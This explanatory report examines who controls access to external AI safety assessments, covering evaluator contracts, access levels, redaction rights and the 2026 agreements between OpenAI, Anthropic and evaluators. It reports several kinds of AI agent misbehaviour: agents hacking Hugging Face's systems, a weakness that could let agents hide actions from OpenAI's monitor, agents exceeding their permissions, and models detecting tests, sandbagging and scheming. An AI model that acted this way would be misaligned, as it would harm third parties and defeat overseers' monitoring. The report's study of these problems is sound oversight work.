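# Who controls access to AI safety assessments: the governance of shared audit infrastructure

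## What AI safety assessments are and which parts of them are shared

An AI safety assessment is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, to find out whether the system could cause serious harm and whether the company's precautions work. Most public debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, and the few companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies test their own models and also let some outsiders test them. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023.

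Outside assessors rarely have everything they need, so they rely on resources that several assessors share: lists of approved evaluators, the computer environments through which developers give them access to models, test suites, software tools, a small group of funders and the record of earlier findings. These resources make up the shared audit infrastructure of AI. A gatekeeper is anyone who can grant, limit or refuse access to an assessment or its results. For confidential material, the gatekeeper is usually the company being assessed.

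### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. One evaluation might measure how much a model knows about making a pathogen, and another might measure how often it lies under pressure.

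An audit is a structured assessment of a system or a company against stated claims or criteria. It may use evaluations as evidence, but it usually needs other evidence too. For example, if a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of its newest model, an auditor would want to see the logs and the monitoring code and talk to the engineers who maintain it, because questioning the model cannot settle the claim.

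Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" for both activities and reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels for how far a sceptical stranger should trust the result. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They write that auditing in their full sense did not exist at the end of 2025, but also that a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was among the first audits at the lowest level. The two statements seem slightly inconsistent. In practice, outside assessors had until then mostly evaluated models and paid little attention to how the companies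 ran themselves.

Assessments also differ in whom the assessor answers to. An internal assessor answers to the developer's own management or board, but need not be an employee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that staff the function themselves, add outside specialists or hand the whole job to an outside provider. In a contracted assessment, an outside organisation works under an agreement with the developer that settles what it examines and on what terms. An assessment is independent, in the strict sense, only if the developer has no influence over the assessor's funding or conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets minimum conditions for this: developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with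 it or make payment depend on what it finds.

An organisation can meet all of those conditions and still work under contract, as evaluators who see confidential material typically do. A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account needs no such contract, but the developer's terms of use may still forbid some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith researchers from legal action or account suspension. An ordinary account also shows researchers only what any customer sees. To learn more about the model, they need the developer's consent, which comes with conditions.

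### Why outside assessment gained weight in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that use software to carry out tasks on their own), the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Admissions of similar incidents followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded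 evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". At the end of the month executives of six companies signed a White House document voluntarily committing them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a phrase that leaves open which of these two very different jobs they mean. By mid-November California had sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that its attorney general believed showed a loss of control. OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors by then, but many researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the terms far short of Altman's promise.

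### Who takes part

The field of AI safety assessment is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes together probably have a few hundred specialised staff.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and has begun to examine how developers use and monitor AI internally. Apollo Research looks for deception, sabotage and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave. In August its researchers reported that frontier models act slightly differently depending on who the user seems to be, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to be an employee of an AI company. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, covers biology.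 Commercial firms have joined them. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models with its own software platform, and the consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator while also promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses.

Governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which have examined models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. AISI also belongs to an international network of such institutes. AISI (2026) reported in July that the network had completed its first guidance document for third-party evaluators.

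Two groups work on standards for AI safety assessments. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, develops proposals for what an audit should contain. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

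Some of the same people write the rules and do the assessing. Conrad Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with staff of METR and Apollo. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes the Forum's members as substantially tied to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. In a field of a few hundred specialists, some overlap is probably unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will mostly have crossed paths with the companies.

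Academics and civil society groups also assess models, often without any special relationship to the developer. Users, and the insurers, investors and lawmakers who need to judge the risks, depend on the results but seldom have any say in how assessors produce them.

### One assessment from request to report

Five decisions shape any assessment that needs a developer's cooperation: who may assess, what the assessors see, what they publish, who pays and who keeps the record. A hypothetical case shows where each one arises. A developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. The developer claims the model does not work covertly against the people who run it and wants an outside organisation to check.

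The developer's staff first look for an evaluator, and the shared resource at this point is the small pool of people who can do the work. Accreditation, an authority's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and independent enough, would narrow their choice, but in January 2026 it was still a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the matter. The developer therefore chooses its own evaluator, and its choice affects others because skilled evaluators are scarce. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's work inside OpenAI takes up a team of six for four months. That team will have little time for anyone else's model.

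The two sides then sign a contract, almost always a confidential one negotiated case by case, and the developer gives the evaluators partial access. The developer also runs the environment where they work, which may be an ordinary internet connection to the model or a secure site on company premises, one of the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The type of access determines what evaluators can learn. There are three types, and each includes the one before.

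Evaluators with black-box access send inputs to the model and study its outputs. In the invented case, they could construct a situation in which the model would benefit from deceiving its operators, and watch what it does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it generates before an answer. The evaluators could then check whether the reasoning contains a plan that the answer leaves out. White-box access covers the full internals, including the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Training data, source code, logs and company documents fall outside this scale, and Brundage and colleagues call access to them outside-the-box access. They found that most evaluators had only black-box access at the start of 2026.

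A developer can restrict access without refusing it outright. It can cap queries so low that a test takes weeks, or update the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results. It can also give evaluators too little time. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, and that SecureBio scaled back its plans to fit but then received only four. NPR notes that under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

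Evaluators may write some tests for the model they are assessing and take others, along with the software to run them, from a shared collection. Shared tests make results easier to compare. Without agreed technical standards, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results. But shared tests can easily become unreliable. If the questions end up in training data, a later model may do well because it has seen them before, and companies often decline to guarantee that they will keep evaluation data out of training. Whoever maintains a test suite therefore has to decide who may use it and how much of it to withhold.

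The evaluator then drafts a report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Many contracts give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove information from a report before publication. Amodei has said that Anthropic would use this right for security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material and never because a finding is unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who doubts that this distinction will hold and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A shared reporting standard helps a little. AEF-1 includes a list of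 questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest, so readers can at least see how the evaluators worked.

The developer, a charitable foundation or a government may pay for the salaries and computing power an assessment requires. The money may also come from pooled funding, which is money from many sources that a body outside the developer's control distributes to evaluators. Evaluators may depend on developers for more than money. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it discloses that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Pooled funding could pay for computing, but only the developer can supply its next unreleased model.

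After an assessment, the developer has the confidential version of the findings, and the public sees only parts of them. A summary may appear in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. The evaluator may also publish its own account, as Apollo Research did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on its *Scheming research* page. Some developers do not name their outside evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions third-party testing without identifying who did it.

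There appears to be no common repository of frontier AI audits. The closest thing that Brundage and colleagues describe is an "AI assurance tracker", a public platform that would list each company's policies, incident reports, lead auditor and recent safety publications. It was still only a proposal in January 2026. Some of the material has its own database, such as the AI Incident Database for reports of harm. Anyone who wants to know whether two evaluators found the same weakness in two companies' models has to compare system cards and evaluators' websites, which use different formats and leave out the passages that the companies withheld.

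## How AI developers choose evaluators and control what they publish

A developer can withhold passages of an assessment because the evaluator agreed to that in a contract. It usually also settles who gets access, what they may examine, whom they may talk to and what happens to their draft. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but in 2026 several evaluators described terms they had accepted. Their accounts show which decisions each clause leaves to the developer.

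Most of the evidence comes from four arrangements. The first is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is a pilot review that METR and Redwood ran in the same weeks of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times covered it in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The third is Anthropic's agreement with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which Anthropic announced on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The fourth is the set of agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and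 Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Duration | Scope | Access | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Six days over three visits, 29 July to 16 August | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, OpenAI staff | Public report; OpenAI could redact any non-public information; the evaluators could state whether important material was missing |
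| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | The monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, on OpenAI's devices | 61-page report for OpenAI; broad public summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Five-year investment plan | Testing and red-teaming of models, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's", with details open at the announcement | Open at the announcement |
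| OpenAI's November agreements | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Apollo: covert subversion by models. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals during training | Selected models, intermediate versions, data, records and staff, different for each evaluator | Apollo: two public reports, subject to redaction and attestation. Transluce: nothing public on internal-only models. Goodfire: mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

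### Invitation

The developer decides whether to invite evaluators and for how long. OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put its data together, so the company invited them back in early August to resolve these and run more experiments. They noted gaps in their second report, and OpenAI then invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on that last visit that a label they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the agents' joint work. OpenAI was more forthcoming than its original invitation required, but it could have stopped after two days, and the published report might then have contained the mistake.

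The developer also picks the evaluating organisation. Anthropic chose Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also in talks for METR to take on parts of the work with its own funding. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against a handful of entities controlling oversight.

A developer's choice of evaluator can also restrict what its competitors' evaluators can do. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies and evaluators have discussed a rule that would protect trade secrets by stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered individuals, an evaluator could assign different people to each company. If it covered whole organisations, each contract would make one of a few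 dozen qualified bodies unavailable to other developers, and nobody could compare two developers from the inside. A rule covering organisations would also conflict with Anthropic's plans, since the company has said that Accenture will work with other AI developers too, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*.

### Scope

OpenAI set the dates that the Hugging Face investigation covered. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

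The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms and confining the work to a single week. The second criticism is a little unfair, because the agreed period was two and a half weeks, although nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. But the newspaper says the whole episode lasted two months, and for the rest of that time readers depend largely on OpenAI's own 38-page report, which covers a longer period in less depth. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had invited the researchers into its offices.

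Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the access METR wanted included running the models involved and analysing their training data. With this access, investigators could investigate whether a particular part of the training had caused the misbehaviour. OpenAI agreed to a narrower scope, which was better suited to establishing what the agents did during the attack and how they reasoned about it.

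In the November agreements, OpenAI again set the limits on the evaluator's work. METR may choose its own priorities and design its own experiments, but it may study only one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its behaviour). In a footnote quoted by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The two had provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not yet settled its scope.

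Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that safeguards would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access extends only to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mostly to help OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi reasonably compares this to ordinary contract work.

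A narrow scope makes sense because six people with four months cannot examine a whole company, and precise claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. But the developer influences which claims are examined. If Apollo's staff noticed a serious problem unrelated to the four claims, the access agreement would give them little means of investigating it.

### Approval of staff and supervision on site

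The public terms cover the developer's staff more than the evaluator's. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. In the pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and the two had access to some of OpenAI's technical staff. According to thezvi, the November evaluators cannot read the company's Slack, where much everyday discussion takes place, so they depend more heavily on interviews with people OpenAI has approved.

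This clause matters because an evaluator often learns of a problem from someone who isn't on the official list of contacts. Suppose an engineer on a small team knows that a monitoring tool missed a week of activity. An evaluator free to walk around the building might hear about it over lunch, but one who must propose names has to know already that the engineer exists. Apollo's right to suggest people therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI can defend the restriction as a way to protect confidentiality and its staff's time.

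In the pilot, OpenAI employees accompanied both researchers on site. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, so they presumably could not go back to the underlying code after their three weeks ended. Developers want similar precautions for embedded evaluators. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having the developer's employees observe embedded teams while they work.

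The pilot's results show why a developer would want such precautions. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that could have allowed agents to hide many of their actions from it. They also found a possible way for coding agents to exceed their permissions. A detailed public account could have helped an attacker, or conceivably a model. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended.

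An employee who doubts a safeguard may be less willing to say so with a colleague observing. None of the evaluators' accounts describes this happening, but the risk is obvious enough that a contract could provide for private conversations.

### Draft review and redaction

Once the evaluators have written a draft, the developer can comment on it and, separately, require deletions. OpenAI asked for redactions to the Hugging Face report and also commented on it. In response to the comments, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of this is ordinary fact-checking, which most authors would welcome from people who know the system. Changes of emphasis are harder to assess because readers never see the earlier version.

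In that investigation, OpenAI agreed at the start that the authors could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information, which included nearly all the evidence. In practice, it removed less than it was allowed to. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The authors paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts and part of one agent's name.

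At the top of the report, the authors state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They had agreed with OpenAI that this statement would reveal any important redaction that they could not find a way to describe together. It tells readers whether the authors consider the redactions important, but readers still have to trust that judgement.

The pilot had no such safeguard. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports their explanation that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. This is a fair defence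 of a trial run. But the same organisations carried out two assessments at the same developer in overlapping weeks, under different rules about whether the public could learn of a redaction. The work itself does not seem to require that difference, since evaluators can say that material is missing without revealing it.

In an unusually frank footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. Comparing the redactions with the contract would therefore not reveal all of OpenAI's influence on the text, because part of it came through the writers' own choices rather than any clause.

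### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's November agreement is the most detailed of the published terms. Apollo will write two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on evaluations, internal use and whether safeguards would detect subversive reasoning. Each will describe methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. In both cases, OpenAI promises not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable.

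The promise is useful, but it concerns OpenAI's motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. A record of how OpenAI rewards its models during training might be both a valuable trade secret and the best evidence that training encouraged deception. OpenAI could honestly redact it to protect the trade secret. Readers would then have to decide how far to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing that evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that this kind of overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

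Apollo has the right to describe the limits on its own work, and TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo regards OpenAI's consent to this as an essential element of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to share a dataset, Apollo can name the refusal as a limitation and lower its confidence. Readers may then wonder what the dataset contains, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. However, the right cannot give Apollo the missing evidence, and it is most useful when Apollo knows that something is missing. Apollo still wants the same access as an employee, with all relevant data, logs and documents, even those a developer would prefer to hide.

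Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring tool had missed a week of activity, Apollo could look for the gap in any logs it had access to. If it found the gap, it could publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not publish the statement as a finding.

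The rule is sensible because employees misremember, speculate and sometimes discuss systems they don't know well, whereas a formal attestation commits the company to a version of the facts. The rule also protects OpenAI from a report based on casual remarks. It causes problems when the company has the most to lose, because the only witness may be an employee, the supporting records may be out of scope, and OpenAI can withhold the attestation. A request for attestation could also reveal who talked, especially if OpenAI approved only a few people for interview.

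Transluce agreed not to share any results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public. This restriction covers the kind of system that caused the most public concern in 2026, since the Hugging Face agents included a model that OpenAI had not released.

### The September promises and the October negotiations

Both companies had promised more than this. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called on all frontier AI companies to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to report incidents, assess the alignment of a company's models and check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments. He also said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, and days later the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

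In its announcement with Accenture, Anthropic repeated the promise of access but left most practical questions open. The company wrote that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture's press release lists the tasks and praises Faculty's experience testing models for leading AI companies, but gives no publication terms.

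On 13 October, Reuters reported that, according to two people familiar with the private talks, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. As recently as 5 October, they said, both companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common across the technology industry, as Reuters notes, but most suppliers bound by them are not hired to inform the public about a danger.

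Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. But for new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. This right of approval is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control", and if Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, it would apply to Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. It also gives new firms a reason to be agreeable, since they need to establish a good relationship with Anthropic before they can publish without its approval.

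OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The Hugging Face report fits this description, but the pilot does not, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions there. OpenAI may have changed its practice between the pilot and its statement, but the summary appeared nine days after the statement and still followed the older rule.

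Accounts of the negotiations rely on anonymous sources, and both companies dispute parts of them. Still, the companies' own replies confirm the main point, that they expect some control over what an evaluator's report contains. How much control, and over whom, remains in dispute. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which calls for evaluators to have independent control of their findings.

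The November terms fall between the promises and the demands that Reuters described. OpenAI has kept a good part of its promise of editorial independence, because Apollo controls its own conclusions, but it has not given Apollo control over the evidence. The access is clearly less than an employee's. An ordinary employee does not need approval for each conversation and usually stays longer than six weeks or four months. Transluce also expects less access than an employee has. None of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the first task on Amodei's list.

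OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says that longer embedded engagements will follow. The company's announcement, quoted by ITPro, links them to its commitments under the White House Accord. Thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The omission may mean that OpenAI has quietly adopted the weaker standard, or only that it considered a pilot too small to fulfil the pledge. A second phase with wider access would be better evidence of OpenAI's position than a statement.

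### The dismissal of three researchers

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the strongest critics of the November terms. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in some way during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

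The researchers publicly argue that the arrangement's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, and they regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary when Altman had already committed the company to employee-like access, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer.

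Balesni's account of the negotiations fits what Reuters reported from other sources, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. A company that holds secrets has to be able to discipline staff who leak them, but the reason given for the dismissals does not by itself show whether OpenAI punished a real breach or reacted to cooperation it disliked. To tell, an outsider would need to know what information the three passed on, to whom, and with what permission.

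The effect on future assessments depends only partly on the answer. Thezvi warns of a chilling effect. An employee interviewed by Apollo has to judge on the spot which details the agreement covers, and now knows that colleagues lost their jobs over a question of this kind, so the cautious choice is to say less. The open letter's conditions include protection from retaliation, and a contract could extend that protection to employees by stating what they may tell an evaluator without asking first.

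### The December dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks of the November announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, used Apollo's right to speak about its own limits. He disclosed that OpenAI had restricted the assessment to one part of a single model's training, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). A technical employee of OpenAI responded that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model, which Elbadil calls GPT-Next. Nightingale, a cybersecurity group, said in a memo that the access was insufficient for the assessment and that Apollo might be unable to reach a final conclusion. On 3 December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, affirmed the company's commitment to safety, which does not answer the complaint about limited access.

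Elbadil reports the exchange second-hand, so the details may be inaccurate. The two main statements could also both be true, since one complete run can be a large amount of material and still be much less than Apollo expected. OpenAI had announced in November that the first stage would include selected public and unreleased models, along with relevant training data and records of interventions. Access to only one run would be narrower than that description suggests, but the agreement also limited Apollo to specific models and periods, so OpenAI may have stayed within the wording.

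The restriction's severity depends on which stage it covers. For Apollo's first report, on training incentives, the record of one full training run of a frontier model could be enough to find an incentive for subversion, though not to show that other models have none. For the second report, Apollo has to assess whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them internally, which the record of a training run would not show.

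## How much access an assessment needs

Whether a restriction on access matters depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator can check whether a loan-screening model treats men and women differently by submitting enough applications and comparing the answers. Apollo's question at OpenAI, whether models work covertly against their developers, is much harder to answer this way, because a deceptive model might give the same answers as an honest one.

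### What outputs leave open

The best-known argument for deeper access comes from a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, which concludes that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits. Apollo Research, one of the organisations involved, gives the reasoning in a short note, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Tests of inputs and outputs can establish that a model behaves in a certain way, but evaluators have to look inside it to understand why. For example, a model might refuse a thousand requests for help with a poison because training has made it averse to such requests, or because it has detected that it is being tested, and the refusals would look identical in either case.

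Models that recognise tests have since become a practical problem. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic have all shown that frontier models can reliably distinguish evaluations from real use. Some models also reason about how to respond, and may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. In May, Apollo Research (2026) concluded that, for this reason, outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

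Experiments support the argument to varying degrees. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites two. In the first, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to ordinary queries failed. Because the successful team had both weights and data, the result does not show which made the difference. In the second, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026), lie detectors that read a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that read its outputs.

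### Risks that arise before the model is finished

Even full white-box access may not help if evaluators only get the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. It must avoid obvious misbehaviour while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would have done in other circumstances. An earlier version of the model might have failed to meet either condition. For example, it might have reasoned openly about pleasing whoever graded its work, until further training made the reasoning look better without removing the aim.

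Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect during training, though it says it is very uncertain. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. This supports Apollo's view only in part, because it shows that a worrying tendency can grow during training but not that the tendency later becomes hidden.

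Apollo Research describes three depths of access to a training run. One is checkpoint evaluation, in which evaluators test saved intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, to see whether a tendency rises and then vanishes. The developer can run the evaluator's tests and return the results, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is better because the evaluator can follow up on anything odd.

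Data inspection also covers the examples, tasks and reward signals used to train the model. Checkpoint tests can reveal that a model schemes in an artificial scenario, but the training records can show whether it schemed on its actual training tasks and was rewarded for it. They can also help locate the cause. A developer can remove one faulty dataset fairly easily, but a slight pressure towards scheming spread across hundreds of tasks is much harder to fix.

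In a process review, the developer hands over a record of what it noticed during training and how it responded. Each response may be sensible on its own, but if staff repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning, they may in effect be training the model to hide the problem. Nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much, as Apollo acknowledges.

Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to be used for long periods inside the companies that built them, and perhaps never to be released to the public. An evaluator who sees only release candidates would also miss these systems. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in its November agreements, which cover checkpoints and some unreleased models.

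The December dispute over Apollo's access looks slightly different given Apollo's own July proposal, which suggested that pilots begin with a narrow slice of training data, or with an old training run whose secrets had become less valuable. A slice is reasonable for developing methods, but it cannot support a conclusion about how a company's models behave in general.

### Exchanging access for queries and computing power

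Goyal and colleagues asked how much access helps, and whether evaluators could make up for missing access with more queries or computing power. They simulated audits by training a small neural network, called a probe, to answer the audit question using the information that a given level of access allowed.

The researchers varied three resources. Access (ℓ) started with the model's final output, then added raw scores or word probabilities, then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. Data (*n*) was the number of queries. Compute (*p*) was the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns.

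For each combination of resources *r* = (ℓ, *n*, *p*), the researchers train a range of probe designs and keep the best score, *P*(*r*). These scores form a performance surface, on which a level curve joins combinations with equal scores. If the same curve contains one combination with little access and many queries and another with much access and few queries, an auditor can exchange one resource for the other without lowering the score. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the score. Someone may invent a better probe, so *P*(*r*) is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

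For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort inputs into two categories, and deliberately made some less fair. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered much more than the level of access. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

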